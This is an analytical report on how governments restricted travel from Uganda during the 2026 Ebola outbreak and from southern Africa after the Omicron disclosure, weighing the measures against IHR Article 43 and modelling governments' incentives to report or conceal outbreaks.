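In *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), WHO told other states that it did not recommend suspending flights from the affected countries or denying entry to travellers from them. This was more specific than its 2014 advice against a "general ban", which had let Canada reply that its visa suspension was not general. No government could use that argument about an entry ban in 2026. But the new wording is also weaker, because WHO said only that it did not recommend such measures, whereas in 2014 it said there should be no general ban.

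WHO also asked every state to report any measure that affected international traffic, although Article 43 requires a report only if the interference is significant.

### Which governments shut out Uganda?

Several other governments followed the United States. Most treated the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan the same way, although the DRC had nearly all the cases.

On 6 June, the United Arab Emirates stopped issuing new visas to nationals of the three countries and refused travellers who came from them, even if they travelled through another country (Dada, *United States Extends Travel Ban To 3 African Countries*, 2026). Saudi Arabia did much the same and also banned its citizens from travelling there (Pulse Uganda, *Ugandan Government pushed to impose retaliatory ban on Emirates flights*, 2026). Canada imposed measures that were to last until 29 August. On 27 November, it extended a version of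 them for another 90 days (Pulse Uganda, *Canada extends Ebola travel restrictions for Uganda to February 2027*, 2026).

| Government | Main restriction affecting Uganda | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No entry for foreigners who had been there in the previous 21 days | From 18 May; latest order runs to 10 December |
| UAE | No new visas for Ugandans; no entry for travellers until they had spent more than 21 days elsewhere | 6 June to 26 September |
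| Saudi Arabia | No visas; no entry for anyone who had stayed there in the previous 21 days | In force in August |
| Canada | Suspension of visas and permits held by residents of Uganda | In force in August; extended to 25 February 2027 |

At one stage, at least 15 countries had some restriction that affected Uganda, according to Pulse Uganda's *UAE finally lifts Ebola travel restrictions on Ugandans after four months* (2026). The article doesn't list the countries or explain how they were counted, and the number may include mild measures. So it can't be compared with the 58 states of 2015, for which Rhymer and Speare published a country-by-country table.

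Canada's suspension applies to people abroad whose visa or permit applications stated that they lived in Uganda, the DRC or South Sudan. Foreigners from elsewhere who have just visited Uganda may still enter if they quarantine for 21 days. A Kenyan tourist can therefore go straight from Kampala to Toronto, while a resident of Uganda who has spent the past two months in London falls under the suspension.

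An address on an old application is a poor measure of recent exposure. Canada regards quarantine as adequate for the Kenyan but has not explained why it would fail for the Ugandan. Its quarantine rule now uses the right period, unlike the three-month rule of 2014, but the test for residents of the three countries is even less related to exposure than it was then.

Airlines played a different role from the one recorded in WHO's 2014 log. Dubai-based Emirates kept flying to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, five times a week while the UAE refused entry to most Ugandans. The Ugandan tourism businessman Amos Wekesa complained that Uganda Airlines could no longer serve Dubai, because most of its passengers on that route were Ugandans travelling for business. If he is right, the airline lost its passengers to a government ban and did not itself choose to stay away. Wekesa called on Uganda to ban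 Emirates until Dubai readmitted Ugandans.

The government did not follow his advice. In September Prime Minister Robinah Nabbanja raised the restrictions with the UAE's deputy prime minister in Dubai, and she acknowledged that they were hurting trade. On 26 September the UAE lifted them for Uganda but kept them for the DRC and South Sudan.

Uganda received 1.64 million international visitors in 2025 and earned about US$1.62 billion from tourism, according to Pulse Uganda's *Outrage as US retains Uganda on Level 4 ‘Do Not Travel’ advisory* (2026). In May 2026 a tour operator reported that clients were cancelling safaris and demanding refunds. They may have been reacting to the outbreak itself, or to the US State Department's decision on 17 May to raise its travel warning for Uganda to the highest level. That warning also cites crime, terrorism and civil unrest. As in West Africa, the losses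 caused by entry bans are hard to separate from losses that would have occurred without them.

### Uganda's outbreak ended, but the American ban continued

Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Fifteen patients had brought the infection from the DRC, and the other five caught it through them. In mid-June, New Vision's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions* (2026) noted that public health officials around the world had broadly praised the country's response. Uganda reported its last case on 21 June, the day CDC first renewed its order.

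A month later the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, asked the United States to take Uganda off the list. All 836 known contacts of patients had completed their monitoring. Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that countries which detect outbreaks early and report them transparently deserve recognition and support. The agency proposed screening at departure and arrival, health declarations, and monitoring of travellers according to their exposure.

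Uganda declared its outbreak over on 28 July, and WHO did so on 27 August. The usual rule is that an Ebola outbreak ends 42 days after the last patient has twice tested negative. Uganda seems to have counted from 16 June, when the last patient infected inside the country left hospital. But a patient infected in the DRC was in treatment until 16 July, and 42 days from then gives WHO's date. By the usual rule, then, governments that kept their restrictions through most of August did so while the outbreak was still going on.

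In its order of 12 August, *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), CDC accepted that Uganda had contained its outbreak, but justified the suspension mainly by the outbreak in the neighbouring DRC. Confirmed cases there had risen from 1,873 on 13 July to 4,318 on 9 August, and some assessments suggested the true number was two to four times higher. Health workers were tracing about 78 percent of contacts, below the 95 percent CDC considered necessary to slow the spread. People were still crossing into Uganda by land, and CDC thought the danger was greatest among health workers and in the western districts where sick travellers go for treatment.

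CDC argued that an infected person can feel well for up to 21 days, long enough to change planes in Nairobi, Brussels or Dubai and reach the United States before developing a fever. Airport staff checking for symptoms would miss such a person. CDC gave the example of a doctor who caught Ebola while treating patients in the DRC, travelled abroad, and was diagnosed only after arriving in France.

CDC also said that the ban left American health officials with fewer foreigners from the region to monitor, so they could concentrate on returning US citizens. The government directed the remaining arrivals to particular airports, which CDC said made it easier to assess their exposure and follow up with them.

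This last argument is the most defensible under Article 43, since monitoring every arrival is not "reasonably available" to a health service with too few staff. But the order does not give the number of arrivals from Uganda or estimate how many more travellers officials could have monitored. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether capacity was the constraint.

A more basic weakness of the border argument is that the order already barred foreigners who had been in the DRC within 21 days, whatever route they took. A foreigner who caught Ebola in Ituri, crossed into Uganda and flew from Entebbe was already barred because of the visit to Ituri. Adding Uganda could help only against people who became infected there or who hid a visit to the DRC. By August, Uganda had found no new infection inside the country for weeks. Concealed travel was still a real possibility because many people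 cross the border informally. CDC hinted at this when it wrote that complicated itineraries can obscure where a journey began, but it did not estimate how common concealed travel was.

CDC's formal determination also fits the law somewhat awkwardly. US law allows such an order because of "the existence" of a dangerous disease in a foreign country, but CDC could say only that Ebola was "recently present" in Uganda. It could not say even that about South Sudan, which was on the list because the disease might spread there.

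### The cases in Kenya and Nigeria

The argument for watching Uganda grew stronger in October. A traveller who had gone from the DRC to Uganda flew from Kampala to Nairobi on 2 October and died in hospital three days later, becoming Kenya's first case. *US Extends Ebola Travel Notice for DRC, Uganda and South Sudan* (Sekyi, 2026) reports that the CDC cited this case when it renewed the order on 11 October. On 20 October Nigeria confirmed a case in Abuja in a patient who had recently flown in from Uganda.

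The two cases showed that an infected person could get through Uganda's airport checks. Both travellers seem to have come from the DRC, so the cases also support the narrower rule, an American ban on recent visitors to the DRC. That ban would already have covered both travellers if they had told the truth about where they had been.

CDC did not add Kenya to its list, even though an infected traveller had just landed there. It had kept Uganda on the list long after Uganda's last case, on the grounds that infected people might cross the border. One imported case may well pose little danger to the United States, but most of Uganda's cases had also been imported, and CDC's main worry about Uganda was that more would come.

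Some Ugandan officials conceded part of CDC's point. When the opposition asked in parliament why the bans continued, government chief whip Jane Ruth Aceng, a former health minister, replied that Uganda was free of Ebola but had porous borders with the DRC. allAfrica's *Ssenyonyi Seeks Answers Over Travel Restrictions On Ugandans After Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reports her answer and WHO's continuing advice against travel and trade restrictions on either country. WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, said travel restrictions had no scientific backing as a way to control outbreaks.

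Uganda then imposed its own restriction. On 23 October its health ministry barred travellers who had been in the DRC from transiting through Uganda, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026). The ministry also required every arriving traveller to fill in a contact-tracing form. In November it tightened the rules again, according to The Rio Times' *Uganda Tightens Ebola Rules for Travellers* (2026). Air passengers had to complete the form before boarding, and airlines that knowingly carried people without proper documents faced unspecified sanctions. Ugandans returning from the DRC had to undergo a health assessment and spend 21 days in quarantine or monitored isolation.

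Uganda had complained of unfair travel restrictions and was now restricting its neighbour. But its transit ban targeted the people most likely to carry the virus, and it followed two cases in which such people had passed through Uganda. It also addressed CDC's stated worry better than the American ban on Ugandans could, because it applied before an infected traveller reached an international flight.

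The United States soon adopted a rule that singled out the DRC too. Since 3 November, everyone boarding a flight to the United States from abroad, including American citizens, has had to sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days. According to *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading to US* (James, 2026), a stop at a Congolese airport counts even if the passenger never leaves the plane. Airlines must refuse anyone who does not sign, unless the government has granted an exemption, and must keep the forms for 42 days. The rule is due to expire on 18 December.

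Uganda does not appear in that statement. An American who has spent three weeks in Kampala may fly home, but a Ugandan who has spent the same time there may not enter the United States, and neither may a Kenyan with a green card. A government owes more to its own citizens, which explains some of the difference. But the US government was now willing to delay even citizens who had been in the DRC, so it evidently did not think a visit to Uganda was dangerous enough to justify a delay.

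### Where the epidemic and the restrictions stood by December

The outbreak in the DRC kept growing, with more than 9,000 confirmed cases by 13 October. By 15 November, according to a joint statement by Africa CDC and its partners, the total had passed 11,000 cases and more than 5,400 people had died. There were another 400 to 500 cases each week, spread over eight provinces. After six months, the epidemic had killed almost half as many people as the West African epidemic did in two years.

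WHO had already separated Uganda from the DRC in its advice. When the Emergency Committee met again on 18 August, only the DRC remained in the group of countries with community transmission (WHO, *Second Meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). On 27 November, WHO (2026) updated its recommendations again and called for better security and faster research.

After WHO recognised the end of Uganda's outbreak, CDC renewed its entry order on 11 September, 11 October and 10 November. The November order still covers Uganda and runs until 10 December. Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) reports that CDC has also extended, until May 2027, a separate rule that lets it include green-card holders in any further order. The rule does not bar anyone by itself.

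### What changed between 2014 and 2026?

Governments acted much faster in 2026 than in 2014. Australia and Canada waited until late October 2014, nearly three months after WHO's declaration, whereas the United States issued its order one day after the 2026 declaration. The Emergency Committee had not yet met, so the United States could not have considered its advice at that point, though it could do so each time it renewed the order.

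The United States also changed its position on restrictions. Rhymer and Speare did not list it among the 58 states that went beyond WHO's advice, even though a traveller from Liberia had fallen ill in Dallas in September 2014 and infected two nurses. In 2026 it led the restrictions. The 2026 virus had no approved vaccine, but neither did the West African virus in 2014, so the disease alone does not explain the change.

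In some ways the restrictions of 2026 were better designed. Most used the right period, 21 days. CDC's orders lapsed after 30 days unless it renewed them, well within Article 43's three-month limit for a review. CDC also published its evidence and invited public comment, though it could have kept its reasons private, as most governments did in 2014. But the reviews did little for Uganda. In October, CDC repeated almost word for word its August statement that overland travel posed a continuing risk.

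It is hard to credit the amended IHR with any of this, because they did not change the tests in Article 43 and the 21-day period comes from the biology of the disease. The public would not know if Uganda had used the new route to confidential consultations. Its visible efforts were ordinary diplomacy, and the one clear success, with the UAE, came within weeks of a meeting between ministers.

Uganda's experience also complicates the idea that countries suffer for reporting. The American list depended more on location than on reported cases. South Sudan was on it from the first day although it had no cases, and Kenya stayed off it after confirming one. Had Uganda concealed its first two cases in May, its long border with the DRC might have put it on the list anyway, so it is doubtful that the original American order was a penalty for disclosure. The later renewals are more discouraging for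 other governments, because Uganda had reported its cases, traced the contacts and ended the outbreak, and CDC never told it what else it had to do to get off the list.

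## What happened to South Africa after it disclosed Omicron?

In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified Omicron, a variant of the coronavirus (a version with its own set of mutations). Britain had only just lifted the restrictions it had imposed after South Africa reported an earlier variant. South Africans therefore had a good idea of how a second disclosure might hurt them.

### The Beta variant and Britain's first ban

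On 18 December 2020 South Africa's health minister announced that a new variant, later called Beta, was driving the country's second wave of infections. According to the minister's statement, *Latest confirmed cases of COVID-19 in South Africa (18 Dec 2020)* (2020), a team led by the geneticist Tulio de Oliveira shared the findings with WHO and alerted Britain. British scientists then checked their samples and found that a variant with a similar mutation was behind the surge in London.

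Six days after the announcement, Britain banned direct flights from South Africa and refused entry to visitors who had been there in the previous ten days. British and Irish nationals, visa holders and permanent residents could still enter if they isolated for ten days. The UK government's *Travel ban implemented to protect public health following South Africa COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) linked the decision to new information from South Africa's health authorities.

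The South African government replied to the ban by pointing out that Britain's own variant had appeared about a month earlier. It also said it knew of no evidence that the South African variant spread faster or made people sicker. More than 50 countries were blocking travellers from Britain at the time, according to the BBC's *Covid-19*, so rich countries that find a variant can lose travel too.

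In January 2021 Britain extended the ban to the rest of southern Africa, Seychelles and Mauritius, Travel Weekly reported. British Airways and Virgin Atlantic had already suspended their South African flights because of the original ban, according to Travel News. Britain later put South Africa on its "red list" of countries whose travellers had to quarantine in a hotel or were refused entry. The British High Commission defended this by citing the "continued presence" of the Beta variant, though it acknowledged that cases were few. De Oliveira replied that Delta had completely replaced Beta in South Africa (IOL's *Covid-19 weekly round-up* reports both positions).

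*UK red list for travel slashed to 7 countries* (Carey, 2021) reported that South Africa was among the 47 countries and territories that came off Britain's red list on 11 October 2021. That was 291 days after the first ban. According to the Western Cape Government's *SA's removal from the UK 'red list' is a boost* (2021), some 194,900 British tourists visited the province around Cape Town in 2019 and spent R24,200 each on average, or about R4.7 billion in all. The restrictions put this spending at risk, though the pandemic would have kept many of these tourists at home in 2021 even without them.

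### How scientists found Omicron

On 4 November 2021 Alicia Vermeulen, a junior scientist at the private company Lancet Laboratories, noticed that a positive COVID-19 test had detected some of the virus's genes but missed the one for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. Her colleagues saw the same anomaly several times over the next week, according to BusinessTech's *How South African scientists discovered the troubling omicron variant* (2021). Cases were also rising quickly in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg and Pretoria.

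Four foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission to neighbouring Botswana tested positive on 11 November, four days after they entered the country (NPR (2021)). *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022)) reports that scientists in Gaborone read the virus's full genetic code from the four samples on 17 and 18 November. They found an unusual set of mutations and told the health ministry on 22 November. The next day they uploaded the sequences to GISAID, a database that scientists worldwide use.

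South African scientists got their first results on 19 November. All eight samples in the batch belonged to a new lineage. They then found it in 29 of 32 further samples from around Gauteng, so it was already widespread there. De Oliveira called a meeting of the country's sequencing network on 23 November (CNN), and South Africa reported the variant to WHO on 24 November.

Five days had passed since the first South African results. But the IHR deadline depends on when the government assesses an event, and Nicholas Crisp, acting head of the health department, has said he first heard of the variant on the evening of 24 November. Scientists spent most of the interval finding out how far the variant had spread, which is hardly concealment, though a stricter reader of the IHR might ask why the department heard so late.

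South Africa probably could not have kept the variant secret for long. *VarLOCK*, a later paper on testing for variants, dates the first warning about the mutations to 23 November. That warning was based on three genomes from Botswana and a partial genome from a traveller who had arrived in Hong Kong from South Africa. British media were reporting on the variant by 24 November, before South Africa announced it.

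### From the announcement to the bans

The government hastily called a press conference on 25 November, at which de Oliveira announced the discovery. Britain announced that evening that it would put South Africa, Botswana, Eswatini, Lesotho, Namibia and Zimbabwe on its red list from noon the next day, about 24 hours after South Africa's announcement. South Africa had been off the list for 46 days.

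WHO's expert group on virus evolution met on 26 November, after Britain had already decided to restrict travel from South Africa. On the group's advice, WHO classified the variant as "of concern" and named it Omicron (WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021)).

The UK government's *6 African countries added to red list to protect public health* sets out Britain's rules, which came in two stages. For the first 40 hours, Britain stopped passenger flights from the six countries, and residents who arrived by other routes had to isolate at home. From 4 a.m. on 28 November, residents had to spend ten days in a quarantine hotel at their own expense. Foreigners who were not residents could not enter if they had been in the six countries within the previous ten days.

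Wesgro (2021), the Western Cape's trade and tourism agency, listed other governments' measures at the start of December. The table shows some of the strictest.

| Government | In force from | Southern African countries covered | Who could still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 25 November | 7 | Citizens, who had to isolate |
| Britain | 26 November | 6 at first | Residents, with ten days' quarantine |
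| Netherlands | 26 November | 7 | Dutch citizens, and EU residents on their way home, with a test and quarantine |
| Singapore | 27 November | 7 | Citizens and permanent residents, with ten days' quarantine |
| United States | 29 November | 8 | Citizens and permanent residents, with a negative test |

By 28 November, 56 countries had travel measures meant to delay Omicron's arrival, according to WHO (2021). Not all of these measures were bans. Ireland required a test before departure and quarantine at home, while India told its states to test and screen arrivals rigorously. Forman and Habibi count more than 30 countries that restricted travel to and from the region.

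Britain added Angola, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia to its travel red list on 28 November (Government of Jersey (2021)), and later Nigeria. It removed all 11 countries from the list on 15 December, less than 19 days after the first ban. By then Britain had recorded more than 4,700 Omicron cases (Polity's *UK to remove all countries from Covid travel red list on Wednesday* (2021)). The government said the list had given it time but was "no longer proportionate" (UK government's *11 countries removed from the UK’s red list* (2021)). The United States kept its ban until 31 December. In January 2022 WHO's Emergency Committee was still asking governments to lift such restrictions.

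### Why the choice of countries looked like punishment

Britain announced that scientists had uploaded Omicron genomes from South Africa, Botswana and Hong Kong. It banned travellers from South Africa and Botswana, but not Hong Kong, and from four of South Africa's neighbours where nobody had yet confirmed a case. Wales's health minister, Eluned Morgan, wrote of a link between the variant and all six countries (Morgan (2021)) but didn't explain the link. The American list covered eight countries, six of which had no published Omicron genome at the time of Britain's announcement.

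Switzerland's rules were an unusually clear example of unequal treatment. Belgium, Israel and Hong Kong all had confirmed cases by 26 November, but their travellers could still enter Switzerland with a negative test and ten days of quarantine. Switzerland indefinitely stopped all flights from seven southern African countries, including those without a known case. The Philippines was more consistent, at least about Hong Kong, which it added to its travel ban.

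By 29 November, WHO had reports of Omicron from its European region (WHO's *New COVID-19 variant of concern named Omicron* (2021)). Yet when Britain emptied its travel red list in December, all the countries it removed were African.

Countries had some reason to treat travellers from southern Africa differently. In Gauteng, the share of COVID-19 tests that came back positive had risen from under 1 percent to 16 percent in three weeks. A passenger from Johannesburg was far more likely to be carrying Omicron than a passenger from Brussels. Britain said it judged countries by their travel links and sequencing capacity as well as by known cases. A neighbour of South Africa that did little sequencing could have had many undetected cases. In Botswana, scientists found 15 more cases within a week, all in people who had travelled from South Africa or had contact with someone who had.

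This is a good argument for treating South Africa differently from Belgium. It works less well for Malawi or Namibia, because many countries outside Africa also sequenced few samples and had travellers arriving from Johannesburg, but Britain did not restrict travel from them.

Later research strengthened the African complaint. *Investigation of an international water polo tournament in Czechia* traced infections among Belgian, Swiss and German athletes who had played in Brno from 12 to 14 November. It found no direct link to South Africa and concluded that Omicron had been circulating in Europe for several weeks before 24 November. Ministers could not have known this when they chose which countries to restrict.

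Richard Chelin, a researcher at ENACT, a project on organised crime in Africa, thinks South Africa's own health department contributed directly to the rush of bans by making cases appear to surge. On 23 November it reported 868 new cases, but its cumulative total rose by 18,586 because it had also added 17,718 old cases without explaining them. Chelin does not show that any government relied on this figure, and the British announcement refers to the variant's mutations, not that total.

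### What the two sides said

On 27 November South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". In *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021), it also complained that the reaction to cases elsewhere, in people with no recent link to southern Africa, had been starkly different. The minister, Naledi Pandor, was milder, saying that she respected every country's right to take precautions and that her immediate concern was the damage to families and the tourism industry. President Cyril Ramaphosa called the ban a "slap in the face of African excellence and expertise".

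WHO mostly sided with South Africa. On 30 November, it said that blanket bans "will not prevent the international spread" and could discourage countries from sharing data. But it accepted testing and quarantine of travellers, provided that governments kept the measures short and based them on a proper risk assessment. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states it was deeply worrying that others were penalising Botswana and South Africa for doing the right thing (China Daily).

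At a special session of the World Health Assembly that week, Botswana's ambassador, Athaliah Molokomme, spoke for the 47 African members of WHO. She demanded an immediate end to the bans and said the countries that imposed them had not followed the procedure in the International Health Regulations.

The restricting governments described their measures as precautions. Britain said the variant's mutations might help it spread or make vaccines and treatments less effective. It had found no cases at home, winter was starting, and it wanted to protect its vaccination progress while scientists investigated. Britain thanked South Africa for its transparency in the same announcement. The US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, called South Africa's conduct "a model of responsibility" and defended the American ban as based on "one metric and one metric alone", public health.

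There is no reason to doubt that these governments wanted to keep Omicron out and did not set out to punish anyone, but their intentions made little difference to a hotel owner in Cape Town. The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa* (2021) found it hard to fault governments for trying to slow the variant, since critics had attacked them for reacting too late in 2020, but argued that rich countries might do well to compensate South Africa.

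### What the bans cost

The bans came just before the busiest weeks for tourism. The Economist put tourism at about 3 percent of South Africa's GDP, 11 percent of Namibia's and 13 percent of Botswana's. ENACT gives 8.6 percent for South Africa, presumably because it also counts businesses that depend on tourism indirectly.

Most of the loss estimates come from the tourism industry, which was lobbying to end the restrictions. Two trade bodies, the Federated Hospitality Association of Southern Africa and SATSA, quickly surveyed more than 600 South African tourism and hospitality operators. The operators had lost over US$63 million in cancelled bookings in about a week, according to Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules*. They expected to lose 78 percent of their business from December to March if the bans stayed in place. SATSA's head, David Frost, separately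 cited R940 million in cancellations in the first 48 hours. The two figures may well overlap, since they are nearly equal at the exchange rate of the time.

The head of Cape Town Tourism estimated that his city alone was losing US$15 million a day. Over six days that would come to US$90 million, more than the survey found across the country. Both numbers could be right, because the survey covered only the businesses that answered, but the gap shows that both are rough.

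None of these figures isolates the effect of the bans. The survey counted cancellations since the variant was announced, and some tourists would have cancelled even if every border had stayed open. The forecast for the season also assumed that the bans would last, but Britain, South Africa's biggest tourism partner, lifted its ban after less than three weeks. Still, families who had cancelled Christmas safaris were unlikely to rebook when that ban ended on 15 December. Frost said then that even three weeks had done "incalculable damage" to jobs in the region (Polity's *UK confirms South Africa, 10 other countries to be taken off red* (2021)).

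The economic cost of the disruption to flights is hard to estimate. Britain's flight ban lasted 40 hours, the Dutch ban was to run until 4 December, and the Philippine ban until at least 15 December. The British and Dutch bans exempted cargo, but passenger aircraft also carry freight, so the exemption may have helped less than it seems.

The Economist wrote that the travel bans "may also be hampering" research on Omicron by holding up reagents, the chemicals that laboratories need to test and sequence samples. It gave no quantities and named no laboratory that had run short. A shortage would also have hurt the countries that imposed the bans, because they were waiting for South African data on how dangerous the variant was.

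### Did the British and American bans comply with Article 43?

Both governments could point to a specific risk to health. Omicron had more than 30 mutations in its spike protein, and cases were rising steeply where it had appeared. On 28 November it was still unclear whether Omicron spread more easily than other variants (WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021)), and that uncertainty helped the governments' case under Article 43.

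The travel bans were harder to justify on the test of whether less restrictive measures would have worked. Britain's 40-hour halt to flights had a practical purpose, since the quarantine hotels weren't ready. After that, Britain accepted that ten days in a hotel was enough to make a returning Londoner safe, and it is hard to see why the same quarantine would not have worked for a visitor from Cape Town. A shortage of rooms would have justified treating them differently, but the government said it had hundreds on standby and could open more.

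The American ban was harder to justify legally. US citizens and permanent residents could return from the eight countries with a negative test, which can miss someone infected shortly before departure. The United States could have admitted foreigners with a test and quarantine, and each of them would have posed less danger than a citizen who had only taken the test. It could argue that keeping foreigners out reduced the total number of infected arrivals, but quarantine, which Ireland had chosen, would have achieved much of that too. On 1 December the United States reported its first known case, in a traveller who had returned from South Africa on 22 November, a week before the ban began (*Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant*).

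WHO's advice gave neither government much support. Its July 2021 precautionary advice was meant for countries that could not cope with new variants, but Britain was a world leader in sequencing, as South Africa's health ministry had said the year before. From 30 November, both governments also had to take account of WHO's explicit advice against blanket bans.

It is unclear whether the countries that imposed restrictions notified WHO within 48 hours. Molokomme's complaint suggests that they did not, but WHO asked countries to "continue" sharing their reasons, so at least some must already have been doing so.

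On balance, Britain had a good case for its restrictions in the first two days, but a poor case for still refusing foreigners after the hotels opened. The American ban was difficult to justify from the start. Both countries lifted their Omicron restrictions well within the three months that Article 43 allows before a review. Britain's Beta restrictions lasted more than nine months, and if de Oliveira was right that Delta had replaced Beta, the variant South Africa had reported no longer justified them in the last part of that period.

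## Why would restrictions make a government report late or not at all?

When South Africa reported the Beta variant, Britain closed its border to travellers from South Africa. Eleven months later, South Africa still reported Omicron. Another government might have kept quiet, and Lencucha and Bandara argue that breaking the reporting rules can be a rational response to the risks of reporting. A simple calculation shows when keeping quiet would be rational.

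### When does reporting pay?

Suppose a government has just confirmed an outbreak that nobody abroad knows about. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- R, the loss from the restrictions other countries impose once they know
- A, the value of the aid a report brings, such as vaccines and foreign specialists
- G, the extra harm the outbreak does at home if the response comes late
- q, the chance that outsiders find out anyway
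- P, the added loss if they expose the concealment, for instance because they keep their bans longer or stop believing the government's figures

A government that reports loses R and gains A, so its net loss is R − A. A government that conceals the outbreak suffers G in any case. With probability q outsiders also find out, and it then bears R and P as well. Its expected loss (the average over many such cases) is G + q(R + P). Reporting is cheaper if R − A is less than that, which rearranges to:

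A + G + qP > R(1 − q)

The right-hand side is the loss from restrictions that a government can expect to avoid by staying silent. It shrinks as q rises, because a government that outsiders will probably catch will probably face the bans whether or not it reports. If discovery is certain, the right-hand side is zero and the government is better off reporting, however harsh the bans are.

As an invented example, suppose R = 100, A = 20, G = 10 and P = 40. If q is 0.3, the left-hand side is 42 and the right-hand side is 70, so the government hides the outbreak. If q is 0.7, the left-hand side is 58 and the right-hand side is 30, so it reports. If q is 0.5, both sides are 50 and the government is indifferent.

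At q = 0.3 the gap is 28, so a payment of just over 28 for reporting would lead the government to report. Milder restrictions would also work, but R would have to fall by more than 40, to below 60, because milder restrictions also reduce the loss from being caught concealing the outbreak. The penalty for concealment, P, would need an even larger change, from 40 to more than 133, because the government sees a 70 percent chance that it won't be caught.

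The figure for aid is probably too high. A US expert committee judged in the National Research Council's *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009) that medical assistance is often worth several orders of magnitude less than the restrictions cost. If A were close to zero, the government in the example would stay silent until q reached about 0.64.

The same condition explains why governments may report late instead of never. A government can reconsider its choice every day. At first only a few doctors know about the outbreak, so q is low. As hospitals fill and relatives talk to journalists, q rises, and so does the harm from further delay. The government in the example waits to report until q passes 0.5.

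The committee likewise considers how quickly countries report, as well as whether they do. Its account of avian influenza in East Asia may show this kind of waiting. Indonesia had unofficially detected the disease by August 2003 but declared it only on 25 January 2004. Viet Nam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia declared outbreaks that same month, and the committee thought it highly unlikely that the disease had reached them all at once. It blamed poor laboratories as well as political pressure. Rising q might explain why the declarations came so close together, since each one made neighbouring countries' silence less believable, but that is a guess.

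### How other countries respond to a report, or to silence

The simple condition treats restrictions and aid as fixed. In practice, other governments and WHO choose them, and their choices depend on what they think the affected country knows. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) includes these choices in a signalling game, a model in which one side has private information and the others draw conclusions from its actions.

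The players in the model are a country, its trading partners as a group, and WHO. Only the country knows how likely an outbreak is on its territory, how much it spends on surveillance and what its tests show. The others know only how the risk of an outbreak varies across countries. The country can prove that a test was positive, but it can't prove that it has no outbreak, because negative results are easy to fake.

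The country first decides how much to spend on surveillance. An outbreak then occurs or doesn't, and the country sees a test result and decides whether to report it. If it reports a positive result, WHO chooses how much aid to send while the country's partners choose their restrictions. Aid makes the outbreak less likely to become a national epidemic. Restrictions reduce the number of people an epidemic would kill abroad, but this assumption needs separate evidence.

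The partners weigh their own lost trade against their own deaths and ignore the reporting country's losses, so they restrict more than they would if they counted everyone's losses. A promise of restraint beforehand would not help, because the game has only one round and restrictions serve the partners' interests once the report arrives. The country foresees this. The IHR's bargain of openness in return for restraint has the same weakness if nobody enforces it.

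Partners may also restrict a country that has reported nothing, because they fear it has missed or hidden an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan call these preemptive sanctions. In 2005, for example, Viet Nam banned poultry imports from 16 countries because of avian influenza, and in 2026 the United States banned entry to travellers from South Sudan, which had no Ebola cases.

Preemptive restrictions are hard on countries with nothing to report, but in the model they encourage reporting, because a country that is already shut out has less to lose. Call the loss from them E. A country that reports gives up only R − E, the difference between the restrictions it faces after a report and those it would have faced anyway. It reports if:

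v × D > R − E

Here v is the chance that a positive test is correct, and D is the harm at home that aid would prevent if the outbreak is real. P does not appear in the model. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that nobody would punish a country already suffering a full epidemic, which is doubtful as a general rule.

### False alarms and better tests

A false alarm brings restrictions but no benefit from aid, because there is no outbreak to contain. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of real outbreaks and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time when there is none. A positive result is then correct about 67 percent of the time in a country where the chance of an outbreak is 10 percent, but only about 27 percent of the time where the chance is 2 percent.

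Suppose that the invented values are now D = 90, R = 70 and E = 20. The high-risk country expects a benefit of 60 from reporting at an extra cost of 50, so it reports. The low-risk country expects a benefit of only 24, so it does not. India declared plague in 1994 before laboratories had confirmed it, taking the risk that the low-risk country avoids.

Better tests may not make countries more willing to report. If laboratories halve the rate of false alarms to 2.5 percent, a positive result in the high-risk country is correct 80 percent of the time, and the expected benefit of reporting rises to 72. But trading partners now take a report more seriously and worry less about a country that stays silent. If R rises to 85 and E falls to 10, reporting costs an extra 75, more than the benefit, and the country that used to report no longer does.

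Malani and Laxminarayan stress that this is possible but not certain. WHO also sends more aid when it has more confidence in a report, which gives governments a reason to report. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), the published version of their model, concludes that better detection technology "may not promote" disclosure. New laboratories may still be worth building, but this conclusion is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

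Rumours work differently from tests because the government does not control them. An accurate rumour brings restrictions on a country even if its government reports nothing, which narrows the gap between R and E. The published version therefore finds that informal surveillance, such as scanning news reports, is less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure.

### What happens when WHO can speak first?

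*Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025) models a government that cannot keep an outbreak secret from WHO. Both know how severe the outbreak is, but other countries do not. If the government conceals it from them, WHO can publish the information anyway, though this does WHO some political harm. Ge treats the 2005 revision of the IHR as reducing that harm, which affects the government in the same way as a higher q.

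The effect differs between countries. A ban on a closely connected country also hurts the state that imposes it, so well-connected countries can expect more help and fewer bans, and they report outbreaks regardless of what WHO may do. Isolated countries can expect harsh bans and little help, so they conceal outbreaks unless they think WHO will override them.

A government that expects WHO to publish gains by reporting first, because it controls what the report says and avoids the suspicion that WHO bypassed it only because the outbreak was very severe. P can therefore arise even if no one wants to punish concealment, because foreign governments assume that an outbreak is severe when WHO publishes first.

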